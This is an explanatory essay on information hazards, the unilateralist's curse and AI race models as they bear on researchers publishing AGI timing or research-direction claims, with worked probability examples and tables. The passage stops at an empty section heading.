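# Attention hazards and the unilateralist's curse in disclosing insights about AGI

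## What information hazards are, and what a claim about AGI reveals

Suppose a researcher has good evidence that a training method will bring artificial general intelligence within a few years, and wonders whether to publish it. Publication would warn governments and the public, and show people who work on AI safety what kind of system to prepare for. But every other developer would also learn about the method, including the careless ones. Philosophers and AI researchers call this kind of danger an information hazard, which is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

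Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though definitions vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) is the source of most of the vocabulary, meant something stronger, a system that reasons better than humans in every area. Anyone who predicts when AGI will arrive therefore has to say which definition they mean, because the two kinds of system might arrive years apart.

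Much of the worry about publishing concerns a race, in which competing developers or states each have reason to cut safety work in order to be first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a race between several teams trying to build the first AI. Everyone assumes that the first AI will be enormously powerful, so each team has an incentive to finish first even if it must skimp on precautions. Skimping helps a team finish sooner only if precautions take time, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety.

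### Timing claims and direction claims

The researcher could make two kinds of public claim. A timing claim is that AGI is near or will come by a certain date. A direction claim is that a particular line of research is likely to lead to AGI. People can make either claim without the other. A forecaster may extrapolate a trend and name a year with no opinion about methods, and a neuroscientist may believe that some theory of the cortex will lead to AGI but have no idea when.

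Earlier writers made a similar distinction. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divided information about AI development into technical information (research papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts and timelines, the membership of ethics boards). Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise treated openness about science and source code separately from openness about capabilities and expected progress. He was more worried about the first kind, because if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, and a developer with a small lead cannot pause for safety work without losing it.

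Timing claims belong on the strategic side of that line, but direction claims don't fit well on either side. A direction claim is a forecast with no technical details, yet a developer who believes it will know what is worth building. An argument that forecasts are safe to share therefore doesn't automatically apply to direction claims.

### Six ways for information to do harm

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause it. He set aside trivial cases such as a dictator's order to invade a country, which causes harm because it is a command. He then distinguished six ways information passes from one person to another.

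A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. Whoever gets the details can skip the work of producing them.

An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's examples are making a bomb from a fission reaction and growing bacteria along an antibiotic gradient so that they evolve resistance. A well-prepared developer may be able to work out the rest from the idea alone. Bostrom also counts proof of possibility as an idea hazard. Once somebody has exploded a nuclear bomb, everyone else knows it can be done, and that knowledge alone makes a successful copy more likely.

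An attention hazard comes from pointing at a potent idea or fact, and it exists even when the idea or fact is already "known".

The other modes matter less for AGI, except for signalling hazards. A template hazard arises when people copy a bad model, as a child copies a delinquent friend. An evocation hazard comes from the wording, since a vivid description can trigger mental states that dry prose would not. A signalling hazard arises because people reveal something about themselves by speaking, whatever they say. It is discussed further below, because giving a date for AGI reveals a good deal about the speaker.

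### How attention narrows a search

Repeating information that is already in the library can do harm by drawing an adversary's attention to it. Bostrom explains that an adversary has countless ways to do damage and must search for the best one. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, he wrote, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The defenders' discussion is more useful to the adversary when they are good at identifying their own worst weakness.

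The same reasoning applies to a developer with no hostile intent who is looking for something powerful. Suppose there are 200 published training methods, each equally likely to be the one that leads to AGI, and a laboratory tries them in random order. On average, it will test about 100 to find the right one. If somebody reliable names five methods and says that the answer is among them, the average falls to three. Nobody has disclosed a new method, because all 200 were already public.

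How much a claim narrows the search depends on who makes it. Suppose a speaker names a single method, and she is ten times as likely to name it if it is the right one as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the listener should raise its probability from 1 in 200 to roughly 1 in 21. If she is 200 times as likely, the probability rises to about one half. A probability of 1 in 21 is enough to justify a test that takes an afternoon, but if the test is a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the listener will probably want a probability nearer to one half. People propose routes to AGI all the time and hardly anyone listens, so an obscure writer who names the true route may change nothing, while the head of a large laboratory could redirect a great deal of money by making the same claim.

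Some historical cases look like this. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. It also reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. Neither warning explained how to make a weapon. Motives are hard to establish afterwards, though, and Japan and Al-Qaeda might have pursued these weapons anyway.

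Bostrom argued that discussing an idea that is already public can do further harm, since each discussion makes the idea more salient. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, a paper on biotechnology, applies this reasoning by deliberately omitting the citations from one passage, on the ground that every link to a public hazard makes the dangerous details a little easier for everyone to reach. Its reasoning that a single scientist is enough to release such a hazard permanently also touches on the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of harmful acts to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone.

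Still, it matters whether the information is already public. Lewis and colleagues note that sophisticated actors probably know the easily discovered hazards already or will soon rediscover them, whereas unsophisticated actors might never find even an easy insight on their own. Aird (2020), in *Information hazards*, proposes a quick check of how potent the information is and how rare it would be if you said nothing. Large AI laboratories employ people who read nearly everything in the field, so an essay about a method that every laboratory already has a team working on adds almost nothing. The attention hazard should be greatest for a public method that those readers have seen and dismissed.

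### What the researcher would reveal

She has several things she could release, and they fall under different modes.

A full training recipe, with code, data and settings, is a data hazard. A research paper without the code is a weaker one. Krakovna notes that outsiders struggle to reconstruct code from a paper, and that neural network results in particular can be hard to reproduce because the settings need so much tuning.

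She could instead demonstrate a system and keep the method to herself. That is an idea hazard, since rivals learn that such a system can be built. They may also learn how their own progress compares. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) raises this problem for published safety tests. Scores for dangerous capabilities tend to track a model's overall capability, so a competing developer might see that it is falling behind and sacrifice safety to catch up. The paper suggests high reporting thresholds to avoid sharing fine detail.

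Or she could write an essay arguing that a known method is the one that matters. This is only a direction claim, and so a pure attention hazard. It looks the least technical of her options so far, but it may not be the safest. Lewis and colleagues argue that when a dangerous project needs several pieces of knowledge, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and that any one piece is less hazardous the more of the others are still missing. If developers mainly lack knowledge of which method to fund, the essay reveals the hardest piece, and a competent team can write the code itself. If they mainly lack computing power, the essay matters only to the few firms and states that have enough.

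A bare date, such as "AGI within three years", names no method, so it doesn't help anyone choose among methods. It does help an investor or a defence ministry choose among technologies to fund. A claim about timing can also hint at direction, depending on who makes it. If someone who has worked on a single method for five years suddenly announces a short date, listeners will guess that the method is working. An outside forecaster who gives the same date reveals much less.

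The signal can also hurt the speaker. Bostrom observed that serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots because they fear for their reputations. He identified two hazards in this, one to the individual whose reputation is undeservedly damaged and one to society when the ablest people avoid an important subject. A researcher who is early and right about AGI could well face both.

### Which harms follow

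Bostrom also sorted information hazards by their effects, and three of his categories cover most of what people fear from claims about AGI. In a competitiveness hazard, a competitor learns something that weakens our position, though the competitor need not wish us harm. His example is a rival job applicant who knew more and got the job. In an enemy hazard, the party that grows stronger is an enemy or might become one. A development hazard requires no rival. It arises when an advance in knowledge brings a new capability that leads to accidents or invites abuse by whoever has it.

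The researcher's essay could create every one of these hazards. If she works for a company, a competitor may copy the direction and take some of the company's business. That loss matters little to society unless the competitor is less careful, or the company drops some of its own precautions because its lead is shrinking. Many developers could read the essay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns. If a hostile state is among the readers, the essay creates an enemy hazard. If the essay speeds up AGI so that it arrives before anyone knows how to control it, the result is a development hazard, even if all the developers are on good terms.

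Staying ahead is not a reliable defence. Bostrom imagined a country that cannot keep its secrets for more than about one generation of weapons. If it invents faster, it and its enemy both reach more destructive weapons sooner, and its lead does not grow. A laboratory whose ideas leak at a similar rate would be in much the same position.

It is less clear whether developers behave worse when they know more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. *Information Hazards in AI Races* qualifies that result. Developers who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) casts some doubt on the first of these effects,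 because it links unsafe choices to being behind. However, that finding came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised race that covered only private risk, with no harm to others. On any of these accounts, a forecaster's predicted date for AGI should matter less than a laboratory's, because only the laboratory's date reveals much about who is ahead.

### Forecasts, and the benefits that the typology leaves out

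Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it awkwardly fits a timing claim, which is a forecast. When the researcher says that AGI will come within three years, nobody, including her, knows whether that is true.

The definition already allows for uncertainty about harm, because a hazard is a risk. *What are information hazards*, an explanatory post on Bostrom's concept, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. A forecast involves a different uncertainty, which is about the information itself.

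We can partly solve this problem by focusing on what the researcher reveals that is already true. This includes her test results and the fact that a well-placed person who has seen them expects AGI soon. Rivals can react to both, and both fit easily into Bostrom's categories.

But the repair does not help much if she is wrong. The harm from a timing claim depends mostly on people believing it, since a mistaken date can start a race about as well as a correct one. Whether a direction claim is right matters much more, because rivals who trust a mistaken one spend their money on a dead end. AGI may even come later as a result, unless the money the claim attracts stays in the field and later finds a better use.

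Bostrom stated the other limit himself. He catalogued harms without estimating how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has dangers too, and they are often greater. Showing that the researcher's evidence is an information hazard therefore doesn't establish that disclosing it would do more harm than good.

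In 2017 Bostrom did try to weigh the effects of openness by AI developers. He thought openness about safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds. He found that openness about capabilities and expected progress could help or harm. It could let outsiders plan, improve forecasts of risk, and show a government when and where to step in, but in some models it would make the race worse. Krakovna, working from an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, summarised his view as being that openness about strategic information is likely beneficial. For timelines, at least, that is more confident than his published verdict of "mixed".

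## How one person can undo the restraint of many

Suppose the researcher decides that publishing would do more harm than good, and keeps quiet. If nineteen other people have the same result, her silence helps only if they all keep quiet too. They may be as careful as she is and want the same outcome, but they will judge the risk differently, and whoever worries least will publish.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

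### The model

Imagine that N people can each disclose the same insight. Disclosure has a true value V\*, its contribution to the common good, which is negative if disclosure does more harm than good. Nobody knows V\*, so each person forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error d, independent of everyone else's, and discloses if the estimate is above zero.

If V\* is negative, everyone ought to stay silent. A person mistakenly discloses when V\* + d is greater than zero, which means that d is greater than −V\*. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. Then one person stays silent with probability F(−V\*). Because the errors are independent, all N people stay silent with probability F(−V\*)^N, and the probability that at least one of them discloses is

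P = 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

As N grows, P rises towards 1. The only exception, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working-paper version, spell out in a footnote, is when errors have an upper limit and the disclosure is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good. (The same arithmetic works in reverse when any one member of a group can veto a good initiative.)

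Take a disclosure with V\* = −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A person then discloses only if she overrates disclosure by more than one standard deviation, and the chance of that is about 16%. With four people, the chance that somebody discloses is 50%. It is 58% with five people and 97% with twenty. (Bostrom and colleagues write that the probability passes 50% with four people, but the exact figure is 49.9%, so it takes five.)

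The numbers climb so fast because the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Among twenty people, the largest overestimate averages about 1.87, so the most optimistic person will typically value the disclosure at about +0.87 when it is really worth −1.

If the typical error stays the same, a more harmful disclosure is less likely to be released this way, because someone would have to make a larger mistake to release it. The probability that at least one of twenty people discloses is 37% if V\* is −2 and below 3% if V\* is −3. But V\* is measured in units of the typical error, so a catastrophic disclosure can still have a V\* of −1 if people's estimates of its value are wildly inaccurate. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects estimates to be this inaccurate for small chances of extreme harm. There is little data on such disasters, so people rely on theoretical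 models, and different models lead them to very different views about what to do. Judgements about AGI are probably inaccurate for the same reason.

### Honest people, and the winner's curse

In this model, all N people want to disclose if and only if disclosure is good for everyone. Each person is as likely to underrate disclosure as to overrate it, and the average estimate is right. The group still discloses too often, because disclosure happens whenever the person with the highest estimate favors it.

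The same effect occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Suppose five companies bid to drill in an oil field that is worth about the same to each of them. Each has its own geologists, whose estimates are right on average. The company with the most optimistic geologists bids the most and wins, and it has probably paid too much. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the field. Unlike bidders, who want a profit for themselves, the people in the disclosure model are trying to help everyone.

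Bostrom and colleagues also compare their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if voters judge independently and each is right more often than not, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote. Adding people makes the group's average estimate more accurate but its highest estimate less accurate. A larger circle of careful experts could therefore give excellent advice about disclosure and still be worse at keeping a secret.

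Real people are biased, which adds to the problem. If each person overrates disclosure by half a unit on average, a person acting alone discloses wrongly about 31% of the time, compared with 16% for an unbiased person. The working paper treats that increase as separate from the curse because it would occur even with only one person. If people lean towards caution, the curse might even help by offsetting some of their pessimism, though the working paper suggests such cases may be rare.

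The model also requires people to act on their own estimates without considering why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay on the game theory, says that informal discussions often leave this out. Someone who wants to disclose could reason that their choice makes a difference only if they are pivotal, meaning that everyone else stays silent. In that case, the others must all have judged disclosure harmful, and that person has no reason to think they are wiser than the others.

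In the essay's version, each person receives a private signal about whether disclosure is good, and both answers are equally likely at the outset. Let there be five people whose signals are right 75% of the time, and suppose that everyone else simply follows their signal. A person with a favourable signal would ordinarily be 75% confident that disclosure is good. If she assumes she is pivotal, four people must have had unfavourable signals, and her confidence should fall to 1 in 28, or about 4%. (She can't stop there, because if everyone reasons this way their silence no longer reveals what they think.)

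People don't reliably reason like this. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports data from a laboratory experiment by Holt and Sherman. In a design meant to produce the winner's curse, bidders bid 3.78 on average, while the standard theory of rational bidding predicts about 3. But *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational. Firms in auctions can learn from repeated bids, and they lose money when they bid badly. Someone deciding whether to reveal a route to AGI will probably face that decision once and may never find out whether she was right, so the laboratory bidders seem the closer comparison.

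### When people make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption. People who could disclose the same AI result have often trained in the same few places and read the same papers, so an argument that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

To include this, we can split each person's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of her own. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulate panels of AI advisers in this way. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, each error is √ρ·z + √(1−ρ)·e, where z is the same for everyone, e differs from person to person, and both are standard normal. For any fixed z the remaining errors are independent, so the original formula applies with a shifted threshold. Averaging over all values of z gives

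P = 1 − ∫ φ(z) · F((−V\* − √ρ·z) / √(1−ρ))^N dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and F is now the standard normal distribution function. With V\* = −1, numerical integration gives these results:

| People able to disclose | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% |

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of twenty people discloses is about the same as for six independent people. At a correlation of 0.9 the chance for twenty drops to about a third, and if everyone made exactly the same error it would be 16%, the same as for one person.

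The average correlation doesn't by itself determine how often the group discloses. Suppose the twenty people belong to two schools of thought with ten members each. Members of a school always agree, and the two schools judge independently. The average correlation between pairs is then about 0.47, close to the figure in the table, but the group behaves like two people and discloses only 29% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues make the related point that the correlation between pairs of advisers doesn't by itself determine how often a panel splits or how often its majority is right. They also cite an audit in which nine AI judges supplied only about two independent votes. A commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an essay critical of the idea, gives a human example in which 90% of a population take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Counting people in that population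 would greatly overstate the number of separate judgements.

Although shared errors make a lone optimist less likely, they make a mistaken consensus much more likely. If twenty people judge independently, the chance that a majority of them wrongly favour disclosure is about 1 in 15,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 8%. In those cases most of the group wants to disclose, so nobody is undoing the others' restraint, and a person who checks with her colleagues will hear her own mistake repeated.

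### Who speaks, and how many have to

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of an act does not depend on who does it. This is a good assumption for the genetic sequence of a virus, which works the same whoever posts it, but a poor one for claims about AGI, because their effect depends so much on who makes them.

Suppose twenty people think a certain public method will lead to AGI, and that saying so would be harmful if anyone listened. Nineteen of them write blogs that nobody at a laboratory reads, and the other is a chief scientist. Only her judgement matters, so with V\* = −1 the chance of a harmful disclosure falls from 97% to 16%. If her errors in judging the risk are half as large as the bloggers', it falls to about 2%. The formula should count only the people whose statement would have an effect, who may be far fewer than those who could make it.

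Another commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* goes further, arguing that many people must agree before a piece of writing can have any effect, since it spreads only with an audience's consent. That is a real check when the harm needs a mass audience, but a weak one if a single reader with enough money can cause it. When twenty funders read an essay about a promising method, whether it gets funded depends on the most optimistic of them, so the curse may reappear among the readers.

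In the model, one act is also enough to cause the entire harm, but attention often builds only when several people speak. One article about a research direction may change nothing, while a dozen in the same month may convince investors that they are missing something. Suppose investors react only when at least five of the twenty people make the claim. With V\* = −1 and independent errors, the chance of that is about 20%, compared with 97% when one person is enough. If ten people have to speak, the chance is about 1 in 2,500. The chances fall because the outcome now depends on the fifth-highest or tenth-highest estimate, which is far less extreme than the highest.

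This calculation is probably too reassuring, because people don't decide independently whether to speak. Once a respected scientist says in public that a method will lead to AGI, her colleagues risk less by agreeing with her. If four who would otherwise have stayed silent then agree publicly, her statement is responsible for most of the combined effect of all five.

A mistake may also do no harm if someone can catch it later. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher whose software finds a promising anti-malaria molecule but predicts possible side effects. He thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though many competitors are screening molecules too, because drug development has many later stages that can reveal dangers. Armstrong worries most about tail risks, under-regulated areas and new technologies, where society has few such safeguards. He places future AI,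 though not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

### When one disclosure is enough

These complications show what has to be true before one person can really undo the restraint of everyone else. Four conditions matter:

- The statement reaches the audience that matters. That audience can be very small. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war came he confided in colleagues, and on their account this was enough to trigger Britain's atomic bomb project.
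- The audience believes the statement or can check it. Otherwise most speakers have no effect, and the number of people who could break the silence shrinks to the few whom others trust.
- Nobody can take it back. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse also affects reversible acts, but in a milder form, because people waste effort undoing them and some damage may occur before anyone notices. Their example of an act that people could not undo is Thomas Austin's import of a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859.
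- Nobody has made the statement before. If somebody has, the silence is already over, and a repetition adds only whatever attention it attracts.

A working demonstration of a new method often meets all of these conditions. Suppose a small team trains a system that learns a new profession in a week, and lets the public try it. Staff at every large laboratory will probably hear about it within days. They can test the system themselves, so it doesn't matter that they had never heard of the team. The team can shut the system down later but can't make anyone forget that it worked. If the method is new, this is also the first time anyone has shown that it works. Twenty teams with the same method would closely fit the model, apart from any errors they share.

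One team's demonstration does not always undo the other teams' restraint. An edited video is much harder to check than a system that people can use. A demonstration also adds little if a rival showed the same ability the month before. And if the team keeps its method secret, the other teams' silence about the method still offers some protection.

Another prediction of when AGI will arrive seldom meets the conditions. Suppose a forecaster announces that AGI will arrive within four years. Many people may hear this, but they can't check it until the four years are over, so they have to rely on her reputation. She can revise the date next year, although some people who read the first one won't see the second. Most importantly, forecasters and company heads have already published many dates for AGI, including short ones. Even if all the other forecasters now stay silent, her statement hardly undoes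 their restraint, because their earlier dates are still in circulation.

A chief scientist who has always refused to give a date for AGI might say "two years" and mention unpublished results. Her listeners already knew that some people expect AGI soon, but they didn't know that she does, or that her laboratory has results that persuaded her. The announcement is new information, believable and hard to retract, and it reaches rivals at once.

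For direction claims, the importance of the speaker's reputation varies more, depending on the resources needed to test the claim. If other researchers can test it easily, it works much like a demonstration, and even an obscure author can undo the others' restraint. Reputation matters again when hardly anyone has the resources to run the test.

### Races, and people who are alone

When one developer pushes ahead despite everyone else's fears, the cause is often a race, though people sometimes blame the unilateralist's curse. The two can look identical from outside because in both cases one party's action leaves everyone worse off, but they need different remedies.

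In the curse, people all want the common good but disagree about V\*, so nobody would disclose if they all learned that disclosure was harmful. In a race, developers may agree completely about the danger and go ahead anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models self-interested rivals who each want to deploy AGI first. In a simplified version with two companies, whichever deploys first gains 10 but creates a 20% chance of a disaster in which each company would lose 100, an expected loss of 20 each. A company that believes its rival is about to deploy expects −10 if it deploys first and −20 if it waits. So it deploys, although both companies would have had zero if neither had deployed.

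A worse disaster would not deter either company. If each would lose 1,000, deploying yields −190 and holding back yields −200, so deploying is still better by 10. The shared loss cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's more elaborate model. This result depends on each company expecting the other to deploy regardless, and Tan states explicitly that the model describes a race already under way.

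Telling everyone the truth about the danger would thus end the curse but not this race, which stops only if the developers' incentives change. Both can affect the same decision. The head of a company may sincerely overestimate the good a release will do and also expect to profit from it. The 2013 working paper points out that people acting from self-interest can reach a decision that is bad for everyone either because their interests conflict with the common good or because they misjudge those interests. A critic who calls every reckless release a case of the curse assumes good motives without establishing them.

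One commenter on *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* observes that the model no longer implies that people act too often if they aren't acting for the common good, perhaps because their values differ fundamentally. Suppose one researcher wants AGI soon because it might cure diseases, and another would accept a long delay for a small gain in safety. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about disclosure. The model has a single true value V\*, and it's unclear what that value would be for these two researchers.

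The curse requires at least two people who could disclose. If only one person can, the formula gives 16% for V\* = −1, which is that person's own chance of making a mistake. She can't learn anything from others' silence, since they have nothing to disclose.

A researcher can easily think she is in this position when she isn't. Her co-authors know her result, and her manager and the reviewers of her paper may know it too. People without access may also be able to work it out, so a count of those who officially know can be too low. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, only four governments were thought to possess the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and all of them had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it.

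Other people may find the result later. Suppose that only the researcher has the method today, but five other teams will reach it within a year, and that V\* is −1 for each of them. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will disclose it even if she never does. If one does, her silence would only have delayed the harm by some months.

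## The case for restraint

Some AI safety researchers think their own field publishes far too much. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) asked colleagues to discuss their ideas only in private with researchers they trust, and to keep quiet if they had no such colleagues. The request covered almost all AI research, including safety research. Leake heads research at Orthogonal, an organisation that works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

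Many more people are trying to make AI powerful than are trying to make it safe, and they have more money and equipment. Leake also thinks that a safe superintelligence is much harder to build than an unsafe one, so the smaller group also has more work to do. If safety researchers need ten more years and developers need six, an idea that saves the safety researchers one year and the developers two widens the developers' lead from four years to five. Researchers should therefore ask whether an idea helps safety more than it helps developers, and Leake believes that it almost never does. A design for a safe AI is usually only a few changes away from a design for an unsafe one, and people who copy it may get those details wrong.

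On this view, most of the usual excuses for disclosing an idea fail. An idea that is already public can still be an attention hazard, and even a small effect would be in the wrong direction. A researcher who calls a method dangerous also tells developers that it is powerful, which is what they want to know when choosing among methods.

Leake calls such ideas exfohazards, meaning information you want to keep from other people. Bostrom's term "information hazard" is broader and includes information that harms the person who learns it. Even some opponents of secrecy accept that exfohazards exist. *Self censorship is probably bad for epistemology* says that being unable to talk openly about AI capabilities is a major handicap for safety research, but its author still wouldn't publish the design of a strong AGI. The two sides disagree about how much else counts as an exfohazard.

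A related argument compares AGI with nuclear weapons before anyone knew whether they were possible. Scientists had private information about that question, including hunches from their own experience, and discussing it openly would have had a downside. Someone today may expect AGI soon because two existing technologies seem to fit together. If she gives that reason in public, somebody may combine them and build AGI sooner than they otherwise would have. People who explain why they expect AGI soon often have to name a method, so their claims about timing also become claims about direction.

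Even revealing a strategy can suggest a method to others. The United States justified the Space Shuttle with unrealistic claims of savings. On one account, the Soviet Union inferred that the Shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when that use became known.

The nuclear comparison has limits, though. In the late 1930s hardly anyone was trying to build an atomic bomb, whereas several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build AGI. They already think the goal is worth pursuing, but they could still learn from a disclosure which method to use.

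The ratio of developers to safety researchers can also support publishing. Suppose there are ten developers for every safety researcher, all equally able. Even if every safety researcher switched to making AI more powerful, developers' progress would speed up by only about 10%. But if not publishing made safety researchers half as productive, safety research would slow by 50%. For silence to be worth that loss, the ideas that leak from safety research would have to help developers far more than an average idea of their own.

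Safety research may sometimes speed up AI. People who favour restraint point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers. It came out of safety research and helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a popular product. Others doubt that it sped up AI very much. More examples are unlikely to settle the matter, because anyone who knows a good one has a reason not to mention it. Leake's later reply to critics is much easier to defend than the title of the post. Leake told them that the aim was to make people weigh the costs before they publish, and that research on which goals to give an AI, as opposed to how to instil them, tends to be good to publish.

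### Why a date might be dangerous

A date alone reveals no method, so the argument about leaking ideas doesn't apply to it. But Leake also argues, with some hesitation, that telling the public that AI is powerful does more harm than good. Some companies and states will become cautious, while others will decide to build their own. A single builder strong enough could kill everyone, and the cautious ones would find it very hard to stop all the others. Leake adds that if nobody spreads the news, the people who know will mostly be those who thought hard about AI for themselves, and they are more likely to be reasonable. But investors and ambitious developers also think hard about AI, so silence may favour them as well.

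A government has little reason to race for AGI if it will arrive in 2070, but more reason if AGI is three years away and the government might get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes this danger for the United States and China. Some writers argue that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and that possibility alone may start an arms race. According to the paper, China does not yet appear bent on such a race, and the United States should avoid provoking one. The paper accepts the premise of the case for restraint, but it doesn't ask forecasters to keep quiet, and it reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

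Fear of coming second can drive firms to race as much as the prize does. In standard investment theory, firms that face enough uncertainty should delay expensive steps that they can't undo. Tan argues that a race weakens this reason for waiting, because a firm that waits may lose everything to its rival. Even the prospect of a worse disaster would not deter Tan's firms, which are already racing. The players in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon have not started racing, and they can settle into mutual restraint if the loss from a failed AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

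If both models are right, the effect of a warning depends on when people hear it. "AGI is near, and it could kill us" might help prevent a race that has not begun, but developers already racing would respond only to the claim that AGI is near.

People also avoid predicting dates for reasons unrelated to hazards. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the If Anyone Builds It website gives no date, arguing that nobody can know. It points out that when Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

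### A model of the race

Armstrong and colleagues modeled how the danger of an AI race changes when the competing teams know more. In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

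A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, so a large µ means skill matters more than taking risks. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

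First, suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s·e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e·n), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e·n), or zero if µ is at least e·n.

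If each team knows its own capability, x, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes fewer precautions to have a chance of winning. Each team's safety level is then x/(e·n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Disasters are most likely when all the teams happen to be weak, because the winner will have taken few precautions.

In the final case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. If e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, a safety level of 0.5 would let the runner-up win with a level just under 0.3. The runner-up would prefer that nearly 30% chance of success to losing, so the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. The runner-up could then win only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it gives up. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. In general, the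 leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1.

The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, it is safest for teams to know nobody's capability, not even their own. When enmity is highest, knowing only their own capability is also safer than knowing everyone's, though with five teams the difference is less than one percentage point. In the last row, where teams are less hostile, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only their own, because a leader who can see that it is well ahead takes more care than one who has to guess.

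Direction claims fit the model surprisingly well. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI developers were close to the first case, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which routes were likely to work. A credible direction claim would supply some of the missing knowledge. In the first row of the table, the risk rises from zero to 33% when developers go from knowing nothing to knowing their own capability. But Armstrong and colleagues wrote this in 2013, and today's large laboratories have a much better idea of what their methods can do, so a new claim would probably change less.

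A team can't learn from a forecast date alone how capable it or its rivals are. If the date increases the danger, it is more likely to do so by attracting more teams or making them more hostile. In the model, with µ = 2, enmity e = 1 and each team knowing its own capability, going from two teams to five doubles the risk from 33% to 67%. With two teams and µ = 1, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 56% to 67%. The model can't be used to predict whether a forecast would have either effect, because it takes the number of teams and their enmity as given.

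### When knowing more makes a race safer

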